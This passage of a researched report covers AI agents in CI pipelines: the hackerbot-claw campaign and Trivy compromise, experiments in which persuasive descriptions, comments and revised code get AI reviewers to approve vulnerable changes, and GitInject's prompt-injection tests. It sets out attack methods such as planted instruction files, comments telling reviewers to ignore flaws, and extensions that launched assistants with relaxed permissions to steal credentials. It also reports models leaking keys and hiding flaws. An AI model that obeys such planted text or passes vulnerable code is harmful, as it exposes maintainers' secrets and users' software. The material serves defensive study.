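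The companies have been readier to issue a CVE when a specific control failed than when a model simply followed a stranger's instructions, but they have not been consistent. The permission flaw RyotaK described was a failed control, and its fix has an exact date and version, but he named no CVE in his account, published four and a half months later.

Researchers still have no obvious place to report some attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes researchers who persuaded coding agents, of the kind companies use for security checks, that malicious code was safe to run. The researchers said their report fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. If a company classifies such an attack as a limitation of the model, nobody has a duty to tell the projects that rely on the agent, even when those projects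 could protect themselves by changing a setting.

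## Trivy: attacks on a widely used security scanner

Trivy is a free tool, maintained by the company Aqua Security, that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In March 2026, attackers used it to steal credentials from its users' pipelines. Trivy doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so the attack helps separate the risks that AI brought into pipelines from those that were already there.

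Thousands of organisations run Trivy automatically, often in jobs that can reach cloud passwords, publishing tokens and other secrets. Because it is a security tool, few of them check it for malicious code. An attacker who tampers with a scanner like this can collect secrets from all those pipelines without breaking into each one.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The attacks on Trivy began during a wider campaign. On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper (2026) describe the campaign from the perspective of one target, the monitoring company Datadog. They count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between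 27 February and 2 March.

The account mostly exploited well-known mistakes, such as jobs that ran a stranger's code with the project's own credentials.

| Target | Weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Job ran strangers' code | Code ran, and the attacker took a token with write access |
| Akri | Job ran strangers' code | Code ran |
| Trivy | Job ran strangers' code | Code ran, and the attacker took a powerful token |
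| Datadog's IaC scanner | Script used file names unsafely | Code ran, with little effect |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Script used branch names unsafely | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | Script used branch names unsafely | A command started but failed |
| Ambient Code's platform | AI reviewer read strangers' text | The reviewer refused |
| Datadog Agent | AI issue sorter read strangers' text | The sorter refused |

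*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an account from StepSecurity, leaves out the Datadog Agent and counts four, five or six successes among the other seven projects in different places. These counts are compatible because code certainly ran at four projects and very likely ran at a fifth, Microsoft's, where a step that should have taken milliseconds lasted more than two and a half minutes. The sixth would be RustPython.

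At Datadog, the attacker's command ran 17 seconds after the first pull request opened. An AI system that Datadog uses to spot malicious changes raised an alert 16 seconds after that, too late to stop the job. That command failed, but a second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless change on a new branch. Datadog's rules kept the job's token from altering the main code or the releases, and the job held no important secrets. These limits contained the attack, while the alert let staff start investigating at once. They merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

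### How autonomous the account was

Like Sharma, Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning sent through the Open Source Security Foundation's mailing list. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) described it as "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which fits the evidence better.

Much of that evidence comes from the account itself. It published a log of its recent sessions and a description of its method, which lists 47 patterns of pipeline flaws. The account also asks for donations, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

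Its behaviour suggests that a language model did at least some of the work. It adapted its approach to each project and revised attempts that failed. One of its messages to Datadog's issue sorter referred to specific defences in that agent's prompt, so the attacker, human or model, had probably read the prompt. But a person could have done all of this, with or without a model's help. None of these accounts identifies the operator or establishes whether a person chose the targets and approved each step.

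### Agents that refused planted instructions

The account twice tried to mislead an AI reviewer at Ambient Code's platform project. The reviewer used Claude Code, which loads a file of project instructions and treats it as trusted. In the first pull request, the attacker replaced that file with instructions to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. In the second attempt, the attacker disguised similar instructions as review guidelines.

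The reviewer, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected both attempts and warned the maintainers. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

Sharma calls this detection the "only defense that held" in the campaign, but the same account says the project had also limited the reviewer's tools so that it could not change files or commit code. The worst instructions would therefore probably have failed even if the reviewer had tried to follow them. The refusal still mattered because the reviewer could post comments, and if misled it might have published the false approval. The rest of the set-up was poor because any GitHub user could start the job, which ran with permission to change the project's code.

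Datadog's issue sorter also refused two attempts, one of which told it to label every open issue. These four refusals are encouraging, but a model that obeyed one such message in six would refuse four in a row almost half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had obeyed Khan's instructions in every test of Cline's set-up. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of misleading the newer Opus 4.6, and on a public project anyone can keep opening issues until the maintainers step in.

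### Who broke into Trivy first

Sharma blames hackerbot-claw for the theft that led to the takeover of Trivy's repository. The account did get in on 28 February, when its pull request ran code in a job that held a powerful token. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a stolen token to put a boastful message on the project's front page.

According to Pillar Security, the job's file included a comment that the job never executed code from pull requests. The comment was wrong, because the job loaded one of its components from the stranger's copy of the project. The token also worked across Aqua's GitHub organisation, so the badly configured job endangered much more than Trivy.

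Someone had already exploited the same job a day earlier. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces that intrusion to a throwaway account, which opened a pull request just after midnight UTC on 27 February, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. The attacker closed the request within about a minute and most likely had the token within ten minutes. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) relays a timeline that Trivy's maintainers drew from their audit logs, which dates the first misuse of the token to noon that day, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request.

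The maintainers first thought that both accounts belonged to the same attacker, but later concluded that hackerbot-claw's behaviour differed from the other activity they had examined. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a record kept by the Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, quotes that conclusion and labels as false the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. One person could still have controlled both accounts. But the evidence suggests that the attacker used the throwaway account for the original theft, and nothing shows that an AI agent was running it.

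Whoever wrote the message on Trivy's front page claimed to have revoked the leaked token to protect the project. About 20 hours later, someone with a compromised token deleted years of Trivy releases, made the repository private and put an empty one in its place. Either the claim was false or the attacker had another credential. Pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub's release page stopped working. The maintainers restored the repository the same day and published a replacement version, but recovering the older releases took longer.

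### The malicious releases of March

Aqua Security disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials. In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), Aqua acknowledges that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with some working credentials. Cline had made a similar mistake in February, when it deleted the wrong token.

The attacker returned on 19 March and published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, through the project's release system. The attacker also tampered with trivy-action and setup-trivy, two components that projects use to run Trivy in GitHub's pipelines.

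Pipelines commonly request such a component by its version tag, a label like "0.34.0" that the owner can move from one piece of code to another. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, and all seven of setup-trivy's, to malicious code. Even a project that had stayed on an old version would therefore have received the malicious code the next time its pipeline ran. Projects that specified a commit by its hash were protected from this change because nobody can move a hash to different code.

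The malicious code in the two components searched the job for cloud credentials, access tokens and keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. Then it ran the normal scan. Microsoft (2026) notes that the scans could appear successful despite the theft. The attacker also copied the author names, dates and descriptions from the original changes to make the altered tags look genuine. On a developer's own computer, the malicious version of Trivy could install a program that kept running and waited for further instructions.

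Aqua says it identified and contained the attack about three hours after it began. According to its own list of exposure times, however, the malicious Trivy program remained available for another hour, and trivy-action was unsafe until 05:40 UTC the next morning, about 12 hours after the tampering started.

On 22 March the attacker got in again, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026) puts the exposure from those two versions at about 10 hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a wider window, from 19 to 23 March, which covers downloads of any affected Trivy package from Docker Hub, including the one labelled "latest".

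Aqua removed the malicious versions, restored the tags and revoked credentials across its open-source projects. It also brought in Sygnia, a company that investigates break-ins, and began reducing its use of long-lived tokens. In the project's closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised for failing to protect the supply chain and said that all previously issued credentials had stopped working. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems. In a later post, Robert (2026) objected that Aqua had cited no outside audit of that separation.

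### Where the stolen credentials led

Attackers can use one compromised developer tool to reach the next. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of a cycle in which malware in one tool steals credentials from programmers who make other tools, and the attackers then tamper with those tools too. After the Trivy attack, Aqua reported that the attackers were using stolen npm tokens to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one package to others.

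Other victims of the same campaign included KICS, a security scanner from the company Checkmarx, and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. ramimac lists both, but this does not show that the attackers reached them through Trivy. An attack on LiteLLM could expose the model keys of the programs that use it, even if those programs never run an AI agent in a pipeline.

Kudelski Security (2026) investigated two clients affected by the malicious Trivy code. According to ramimac's summary, attackers checked that stolen Amazon cloud keys worked and then explored the account, but did not set up lasting access. Organisations also had to respond before they knew whether they had lost anything. ASF Infra's *Trivy Security Incident* says only a small number of Apache Software Foundation projects used Trivy's GitHub component. Apache still disabled every outside component it had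 allowed based on GitHub's verification of the publisher, and warned its projects that their builds might fail.

The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua considers the group's involvement plausible but acknowledges that the name could be a false lead. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members of the group in August. Police estimate that the whole campaign stole more than 500,000 credentials and may have compromised over 1,000 organisations, according to *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (iTnews, 2026). These figures cover far more than Trivy, and Trivy's share is hard to estimate because Aqua has no complete record of who uses the scanner.

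### What AI changed

Attackers did not need AI to move Trivy's version tags. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) compares the March attack with the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, another component for GitHub's pipelines, almost exactly a year earlier. Nobody has linked an AI agent to that earlier attack.

AI may allow less skilled people to start such attacks. If hackerbot-claw worked as described in its profile, its operator could have left the agent to find weak pipelines and write a different attack for each. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that agents make it easier for attackers to experiment. But nobody knows how skilled this operator was, and an ordinary program can also find weak pipelines. BoostSecurity's rule-based scanner flagged the flaw in Trivy's pipeline on 29 November 2025, three months before the first known attack on it.

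The campaign provides little evidence that AI made each attack faster. The 17 seconds at Datadog mainly reflect how quickly a pipeline starts a job. hackerbot-claw needed six attempts over 18 hours to steal a token from awesome-go, whereas the throwaway account probably stole Trivy's in less than ten minutes. An agent's more likely advantage is that it can work on many projects without a break, including while their maintainers are asleep.

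The clearest change is that the text of an issue now counts as an input, because an agent can treat it as an instruction, as happened at Cline. AI assistants on programmers' own computers can be misled in the same way. In February, the attackers published two tampered versions of Trivy's extension for code editors. Research by the security company Socket, which Robert summarises, found that these versions tried to start five AI assistants with their permission checks relaxed and told them to look for credentials and send them out. The versions were available for about 34 hours. Robert found no figure for how many people installed them, and no public repository of the kind the second version told the assistants to create.

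Model refusals like those at Ambient Code and Datadog help against planted instructions, but they could not have protected Trivy, because its job ran a stranger's code without involving a model. Keeping the organisation-wide token out of that job would have stopped both the throwaway account and hackerbot-claw from getting it, whether or not either was an AI agent.

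## Experiments on misleading AI code reviewers

The attacks on Cline and Trivy depended on stolen credentials. An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, by getting an AI reviewer to pass vulnerable code. If the maintainers trust the review and merge the change, they publish the vulnerability themselves. Limiting the reviewer's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the attack only requires an incorrect review.

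### Planted instructions and false reassurance

Text around the code can mislead an AI reviewer in two main ways. One is a planted instruction, like those hackerbot-claw left for the reviewer at Ambient Code. The other is false reassurance, an untrue claim about the code in a comment or the pull request's description, which works if the model accepts it. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would still have to assess whether the stranger's claims were true. Projects can't simply ban claims that a change is safe, since honest contributors make them too.

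*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes another kind of text that affects the ordinary software around the model. In some AI auditors, this software drops a finding or skips a whole file because of a label in the code, whether or not the label is justified. Developers can correct that with ordinary programming, but there is no equally simple correction for a model that relies too heavily on claims in the code.

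### Six models under five conditions

The framing effect is the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them. *When AI Agrees Too Much*, a study first released in March 2026, tested six language models for this effect. The researchers gave each model 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones from real projects and asked whether each file contained a vulnerability. Of the five prompts, one was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe.

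Telling the models that a file was vulnerable changed little for most of them, because they already flagged almost everything. The firm assertion of safety had the largest effect:

| Share of files flagged | Vulnerable, neutral prompt | Vulnerable, "safe" prompt | Repaired, neutral prompt | Repaired, "safe" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 9% | 68% | 5% |
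| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 54% | 95% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 79% | 93% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 71% |

The assertion that the code was safe made the models report fewer problems, including fewer false alarms. The researchers also checked how many of the reports on vulnerable files described the real flaw. Combining those checks with the rates in the table shows that Opus 4.5 correctly identified about 52% of the flaws under the neutral prompt and 55% under the reassuring one, while Sonnet 4.5 identified about 41% and 44%. The reports these two models dropped after the reassurance therefore seem to have been mostly wrong. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, correctly identified only eight of the 247 flaws when the prompt called the code safe.

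In this test, the false claim was in the prompt, which the AI reviewer's owner normally writes. An outsider would have to put the claim in the pull request instead.

### Known vulnerabilities in new pull requests

The same researchers then reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into isolated copies of 20 real projects by undoing the fixes. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the other 16. A language model wrote persuasive text for each change and could revise it up to ten times if the reviewer rejected it.

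| Changes approved | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 | 3 |
| Persuasive text, first draft | 8 | 7 |
| Persuasive text, after revision | 17 | 15 |
| Revised text, without the description | 5 | 11 |
| Revised text, without description, commit message or comments | 1 | 3 |

The figures for text without the description count three unclear verdicts as approvals. A commit message is the short note a programmer attaches to a change.

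The first drafts succeeded in 15 of the 33 cases (45%) and the revised ones in 32 (97%). Four changes had passed even with neutral text, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit, so the persuasive text reversed 28 of the 29 rejections. Fixed templates improved on the neutral text in only one of 264 tests, and that success did not recur when the researchers repeated the review. Some templates made the reviewer more suspicious.

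Chance doesn't explain the result. When the researchers repeated the successful reviews, Claude Code approved the change again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. When they repeated the reviews of rejected changes with neutral text, the approval rates were 4% and 8%. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. An attacker can test changes on a private copy of the reviewer, so the project's maintainers see only the version that worked.

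Each project's history contained the original fix, which gave the reviewers one advantage. But the researchers did not let Claude Code run the code under review, and running it might have exposed some of the false claims.

### Two studies of comments

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, July 2026) tested whether code comments alone could mislead four research systems for finding vulnerabilities. Two of the systems ran on small open models and two on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. An attacking model wrote 125 functions containing a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an object that does not exist and usually crashes.

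Without misleading comments, each system correctly flagged between 105 and 115 of the functions. Comments adapted to each system's answers reversed 91% to 100% of those verdicts, while one fixed comment reversed only 3% to 17%. The adapted comments also reversed 73% to 100% of the correct verdicts in a smaller test on another type of memory flaw.

An attack counted as successful if any of up to 60 comments changed the verdict, so some successes may have been due to chance. A system that randomly missed a flaw 5% of the time would have about a 95% chance of missing it at least once in 60 independent attempts. But in the examples Wu and Nita-Rotaru give, the systems' explanations for their new verdicts relied on the planted claims, so the comments clearly had an effect.

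Thornton (2026), in *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers*, found that misleading comments had almost no effect on how well models detected vulnerabilities. The study tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability. The main test compared each model's recall on code without comments and on the same code with fixed misleading comments, which mixed reassurance with instructions. The changes in recall ranged from a rise of five percentage points to a fall of four, and none was statistically significant.

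The detailed results support that conclusion. Across all eight models, the comments coincided with 48 new misses and 53 new detections, a net change of less than one percentage point. Thornton also attributes 28 misses to the comments, across three versions of the prompt. Fourteen of these occurred under the standard prompt, where the same models also found 13 flaws they had missed without the comments. Many of the 28 may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

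The scoring could have hidden some of the harm from misleading comments. It counted a flaw as found if the answer contained any of a list of keywords, so a model could get credit for repeating a word from the misleading comment. Thornton checked 14 answers and found one such case. The problem is probably small, though 14 answers is a small sample.

### Newer reviewers, and attackers who change the code

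*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on 1,062 pull requests that reintroduced old vulnerabilities under 15 types of misleading description. The agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more of the changes under every type, while some weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% under the most effective types. The weakest scores are partly due to the selection of test cases, because the benchmark kept only changes that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had already approved, and both models were among the eight tested.

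The descriptions still affected stronger models. When the same code came with a different type of description, GLM-5 rejected over 80% of the changes it had approved under its worst type. In general, claims that an agent could not check misled it more than claims that the code contradicted.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the methods of the March study, *ALIBI* and *SEVRA-BENCH* on the same 159 known vulnerabilities. It also tested an attacker who revised the code itself in response to the review. The reviewers, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, could both run code. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the change within five attempts and an exploit still worked on the approved version.

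| What the attacker could change | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, adapted | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Description, five fixed types | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Description, adapted | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 70 (44.0%) | Not tested |

Revising the code worked better because the reviewers often approved a change once the problem they had reported was gone, even if a vulnerability remained. This is a failure of ordinary review as much as of framing, and an honest contributor who misunderstood the problem could cause it by accident. Adding only the description raised the success rate to 25.8%, and adding only the replies raised it to 22.6%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Adding both more than doubled the rate.

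### Why the results differ

| | Reviewers | Fixed text | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Eight models, up to early 2026 | No clear effect | Not tested |
| *When AI Agrees Too Much* | Claude Code with 4.5-generation models, CodeRabbit | No repeatable success | 32 of 33 |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Four systems on small or older models | 3–17% | 91–100% |
| Gong and colleagues | Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, able to run code | 1–4% | 1–8% |

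Fixed text had little effect in all four studies, so Thornton's result is compatible with the high rates in the next two rows. The measures also differed. Thornton measured the average change in recall, whereas the others counted an attack as successful if any one of several attempts worked. Counting any success better represents a determined attacker, who needs only one approval, while Thornton's measure better represents someone who makes a single attempt with a standard comment.

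The studies disagree about adapted text, which almost always worked in two studies but rarely worked in the newest. The number of attempts can't explain this for Claude Code, because it approved all 17 changes in the March study within four revisions, and Gong and colleagues also allowed four. The requirement for a working exploit can't explain it either, because an attacker who changes only the text leaves the vulnerability unchanged.

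The newer models are a likely reason. Another is that the reviewers in the October study could test a claim by running the code and were told to inspect every changed part independently. The misleading text also came from a different model, and the vulnerabilities were different. Since all of this changed at once, nobody knows how much each difference contributed. It is too early to conclude that newer models are safe from misleading text when they can only read the code.

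### What hiding the text costs

In the March study, hiding the description, commit message and comments from the reviewer eliminated the effect of the persuasive text. Hiding only the description was much less effective, especially for CodeRabbit, which could still read misleading claims elsewhere. One attack still got through when CodeRabbit could see either the comments or the commit message.

Removing comments also deprives the reviewer of honest explanations. Some of the AI tools that examined curl found bugs by comparing the code with the comment above it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments for a similar reason, citing earlier research in which comments improved vulnerability detection.

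Thornton's figures suggest that the loss from removing comments may be small for short programs. Neutral comments changed the recall of the five commercial models by between −1 and +2 percentage points compared with no comments. Even accurate comments that warned of the vulnerability raised recall by at most three points. Comments probably matter more in large projects, where a reviewer can't see everything that affects a function. The study did not measure false alarms, which honest comments may help to prevent.

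Thornton advises against removing comments because doing so reduced DeepSeek Chat's recall from 93% to 89%. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since the test removed only misleading comments, and removing them raised recall by three to four points for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

### Keeping the text but trusting it less

The simplest alternative is to tell the model not to trust comments. In Thornton's test, this reduced the new misses from 14 to 4. The instruction was much less effective against adapted comments. Attacks still succeeded 94% to 99% of the time for three of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four systems, though the rate fell from 96% to 42% for the fourth.

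A reviewer can also examine the code twice, once without comments and once with them. If the project keeps every finding from both passes, a misleading comment can't hide a flaw that the first pass found. This doubles the cost of running the model and keeps both passes' false alarms. Wu and Nita-Rotaru instead gave each of four systems its own earlier judgment of the code without comments and let it revise that judgment. Attacks stopped working on one system and succeeded about half the time on two others. They still succeeded 96% of the time on the fourth, in which agents debate and could overturn the first judgment.

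The most effective defence tested used a separate model to check each comment against the visible code and remove any it could not verify. Fewer than 3% of the misleading comments got past it. This figure may be too favourable, because the attacker could adapt its comments to the other defences but not to this filter. The filter also requires running an extra model and would remove many honest comments, such as a note about how another part of the program uses a function.

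### Giving the reviewer more evidence

Results from a static analyser can point a model to code that a comment dismisses. Thornton reports that such hints recovered 47% of the missed flaws and calls this the best of four defences. But Thornton had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the test. CodeQL found only 14% of known vulnerabilities in a study of real projects by Li and colleagues, so the hints would often be missing in practice.

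Gong and colleagues tried several stricter reviews on the 33 revised-code attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 5:

| Review | Attacks caught | Cost for all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 | $12 |
| Same review with a different model, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis required | 20 | $50 |
| All changes checked again each round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the underlying cause is gone | 23 | $52 |
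| Working exploit supplied | 29 | $73 |

Checking the underlying cause raised the cost from about 36 cents to $1.58 per pull request, which many projects could afford. None of the reviews rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes. Supplying an exploit worked best, but maintainers rarely have one for a flaw they don't know about.

The catch rates probably overstate the benefit of the stricter reviews. The ordinary review scores zero only because the researchers selected attacks that had already got past it, and it might have caught some of them on a second try. The researchers also did not run the stricter reviews on the 126 attacks that had failed, so they could have let some of those through.

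A project can also tell contributors less about why the reviewer rejected their code. When the attacker saw only the verdict, successful attacks fell from 33 to 19. However, this would also hurt honest contributors, who need the explanation to repair their work. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents resolved 21% of rejected patches with an explanation and 8% without one. Withholding the explanation also achieves little if the attacker can run the same reviewer privately.

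### Whether human reviewers show the same bias

Human reviewers are probably susceptible to framing too, since psychologists first described the effect in people. Melo and colleagues cite a case in which a developer's justification overcame a reviewer's concern about leaking sensitive data, and an eye-tracking study in which people read a patch differently when it was labeled as machine-written. In the "hypocrite commits" experiment, University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately vulnerable patches to the Linux kernel, and some got past parts of its human review.

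These cases show that people can be misled, but not how often, so they can't be compared with the models' rates. *When AI Agrees Too Much* cites research that found models were more sensitive than people to framing, but that research concerned moral decisions. The March study did not test its pull requests on human reviewers, although the researchers expected the artificial text to raise suspicion.

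Attackers have a clear advantage against an AI reviewer because they can practise in private. A human maintainer who rejects a suspicious pull request may remember the sender and look more closely at the next one. The researchers therefore suggest turning off AI security review for untrusted contributors, in case it gives maintainers false confidence. That would discard a useful check, since the two AI reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 vulnerable changes when the text was neutral. Maintainers could keep that benefit by acting on an AI reviewer's objections without treating its approval as a reason to merge.

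## GitInject: testing limits on pipeline agents

A project that doesn't trust an AI reviewer's approval can let the reviewer comment on pull requests but not merge them. *GitInject*, a study of pipeline agents first released in June 2026, tested this restriction and several others by attacking agents in real GitHub pipelines. The only restriction that stopped every attack by itself was one that kept the agent from reviewing strangers' work.

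### Attacks on live pipelines

For each test, the researchers' software created a temporary public repository, installed a pipeline agent and submitted an issue or pull request that contained an attack. GitHub then started the job as it would on any project. Afterwards the software checked the result, for example whether a credential had appeared in a comment, and deleted the repository.

GitInject tested agents based on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, running nine models from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On GitHub, the researchers used set-ups that the agents' makers publish, but changed the trigger in Google's example. The original withholds secrets from jobs on strangers' pull requests, while the replacement supplies them, an option Google documents with a security warning. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's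 agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's, though many of these workflows may not accept text from strangers.

Live tests are slower than simulated ones but much more accurate. GitInject compared three existing simulators with live results for the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live tests, 14 of the attacks succeeded. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators, missed 10 of them. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 but still matched the live results 80% of the time, because most attacks did fail. None of the simulators reproduced the places where GitHub's machines keep credentials.

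A live test can also rule out an attack that seems plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack against an agent that repairs failing tests, and it worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it as outsiders, GitHub never started the job.

### Four kinds of harm

The researchers tried 11 attacks, five of them on more than one agent. The table counts an attack on an agent as successful if it worked against at least one model.

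| Harm | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 10 | 5 |
| Making a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Revealing private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Running up the owner's model bill | 4 | 4 |

Results depended heavily on where the agent found the attacker's text. Six of the nine models refused every instruction in an issue or a pull request's description, except those meant to run up costs. But coding agents also trust the project's instruction file, which hackerbot-claw tried to exploit at Ambient Code. In the vulnerable set-ups, the agent loaded this file from the pull request, so a stranger could write it, and seven of the nine models obeyed instructions in it. All three Gemini models, for instance, refused to reveal an API key when the request was in the description but revealed it every time when the request was in the file.

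One of these attacks needed no credentials. The pull request added security code with a subtle flaw, and its instruction file included a direction for the reviewer to leave that kind of flaw to another team. Claude did not mention the flaw in its review, although it had reported it when the file was absent.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attempt to steal credentials or hide a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model tested, still followed the instruction file, so a project can't assume that the next model will solve the problem. The attacks that failed might also still work sometimes. Every attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, but five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%.

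The researchers repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on other platforms. The results on GitLab matched those on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the credential theft worked every time, even from the pull request's description, so a safe result on one platform may not hold on another.

### What each restriction stopped

The main comparison used the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four steal credentials, four make the reviewer overlook a flaw and one runs up costs. The researchers also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, to see how much useful work each restriction prevented.

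| Restriction | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token with the project's files | 5 | 6 |
| Limit the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including the instruction file | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for known authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, tool and file restrictions together | 4 | 2 |
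| The same three, for known authors only | 3 | 0 |

GitHub's standard tool for fetching code saves the job's access token alongside the project's files, where a misled agent can find it. Turning this off takes one line, had no downside in the tests, and stopped three of the four thefts. The fourth targeted the Gemini key, which the job holds elsewhere.

Limiting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, because each relied on the command line, but it also made the agent fail the one ordinary task that required it. The limits did not protect the reviewer's judgement, since a reviewer can leave a flaw out of its report without using any tools.

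Removing Markdown files (a common format for documentation) stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. This protection may not last. Some agents also accept instructions or custom tools in other formats, which the researchers did not test, and the companies that make them keep adding more formats. Removing the files also prevents the agent from reviewing legitimate changes to the documentation.

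Running the agent only for known authors stopped every attack in the test because all of them came from outsiders. The score of four tasks out of five understates how much an open-source project would lose if it gets most of its changes from strangers, because none of those changes would get an automated review. The restriction also wouldn't help if a malicious instruction file had already been merged.

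Removing the agent's permission to merge stopped it from merging bad code by itself, but all nine attacks still did their original damage. The agent still leaked credentials and overlooked the flaws. A maintainer who relied on its review could merge the vulnerable code by hand.

The cost attack persuades the agent to read a very long description and write a very long answer. At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, 22,100 tokens in and 32,000 out cost:

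22,100 × $0.000005 + 32,000 × $0.000025 ≈ $0.91

The measured cost was $1.11, because the agent resends the conversation to the model at every step. Even a refusal cost $0.32. The researchers estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111. That expense is a nuisance for a volunteer and trivial for a company, and it is far less serious than a stolen publishing credential.

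GitInject does not score human approval. If a maintainer refuses to let a job run, every attack fails because the agent never starts, but once the maintainer agrees, the agent is as exposed as before. Approval is therefore only as effective as the maintainer's inspection, and it uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, so some of the attacks may no longer work. The difference between stealing something and distorting a judgement is likely to last longer, because a project can remove credentials from a job but a reviewer still has to read the code.

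### One issue's path through Agentic Workflows

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in 2026 to run agents in its pipelines. The design assumes that an agent will try to misuse anything it can reach. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), running agents in ordinary jobs is dangerous because everything in a job shares the same access, including access to secrets. Agentic Workflows splits the work into stages with different access. A maintainer describes the task in plain language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a pipeline job with fixed limits.

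Suppose the maintainers of the invented date library use this system to label new issues and have set the job to accept issues from anyone. A stranger then opens an issue containing an instruction to publish the project's secrets.

Before the agent starts, GitHub checks the role and permissions of the person who triggered the job and cleans up the issue's text. The agent then reads the issue in a container, a closed-off environment on the pipeline's machine, where it can read the project but not change it. The key to the language model is in a separate container that forwards the agent's requests. Another container holds the credentials for reading from GitHub. A firewall blocks any website that the maintainers haven't listed. If the agent follows a stranger's instructions in the issue, it should find no secrets to publish.

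The agent can only record the label it chose, not add it. Ordinary software then checks that the maintainers allowed this kind of change, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that searches the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If the output passes, a separate job with permission to edit issues adds the label. For the date library, the worst likely result is a wrong label.

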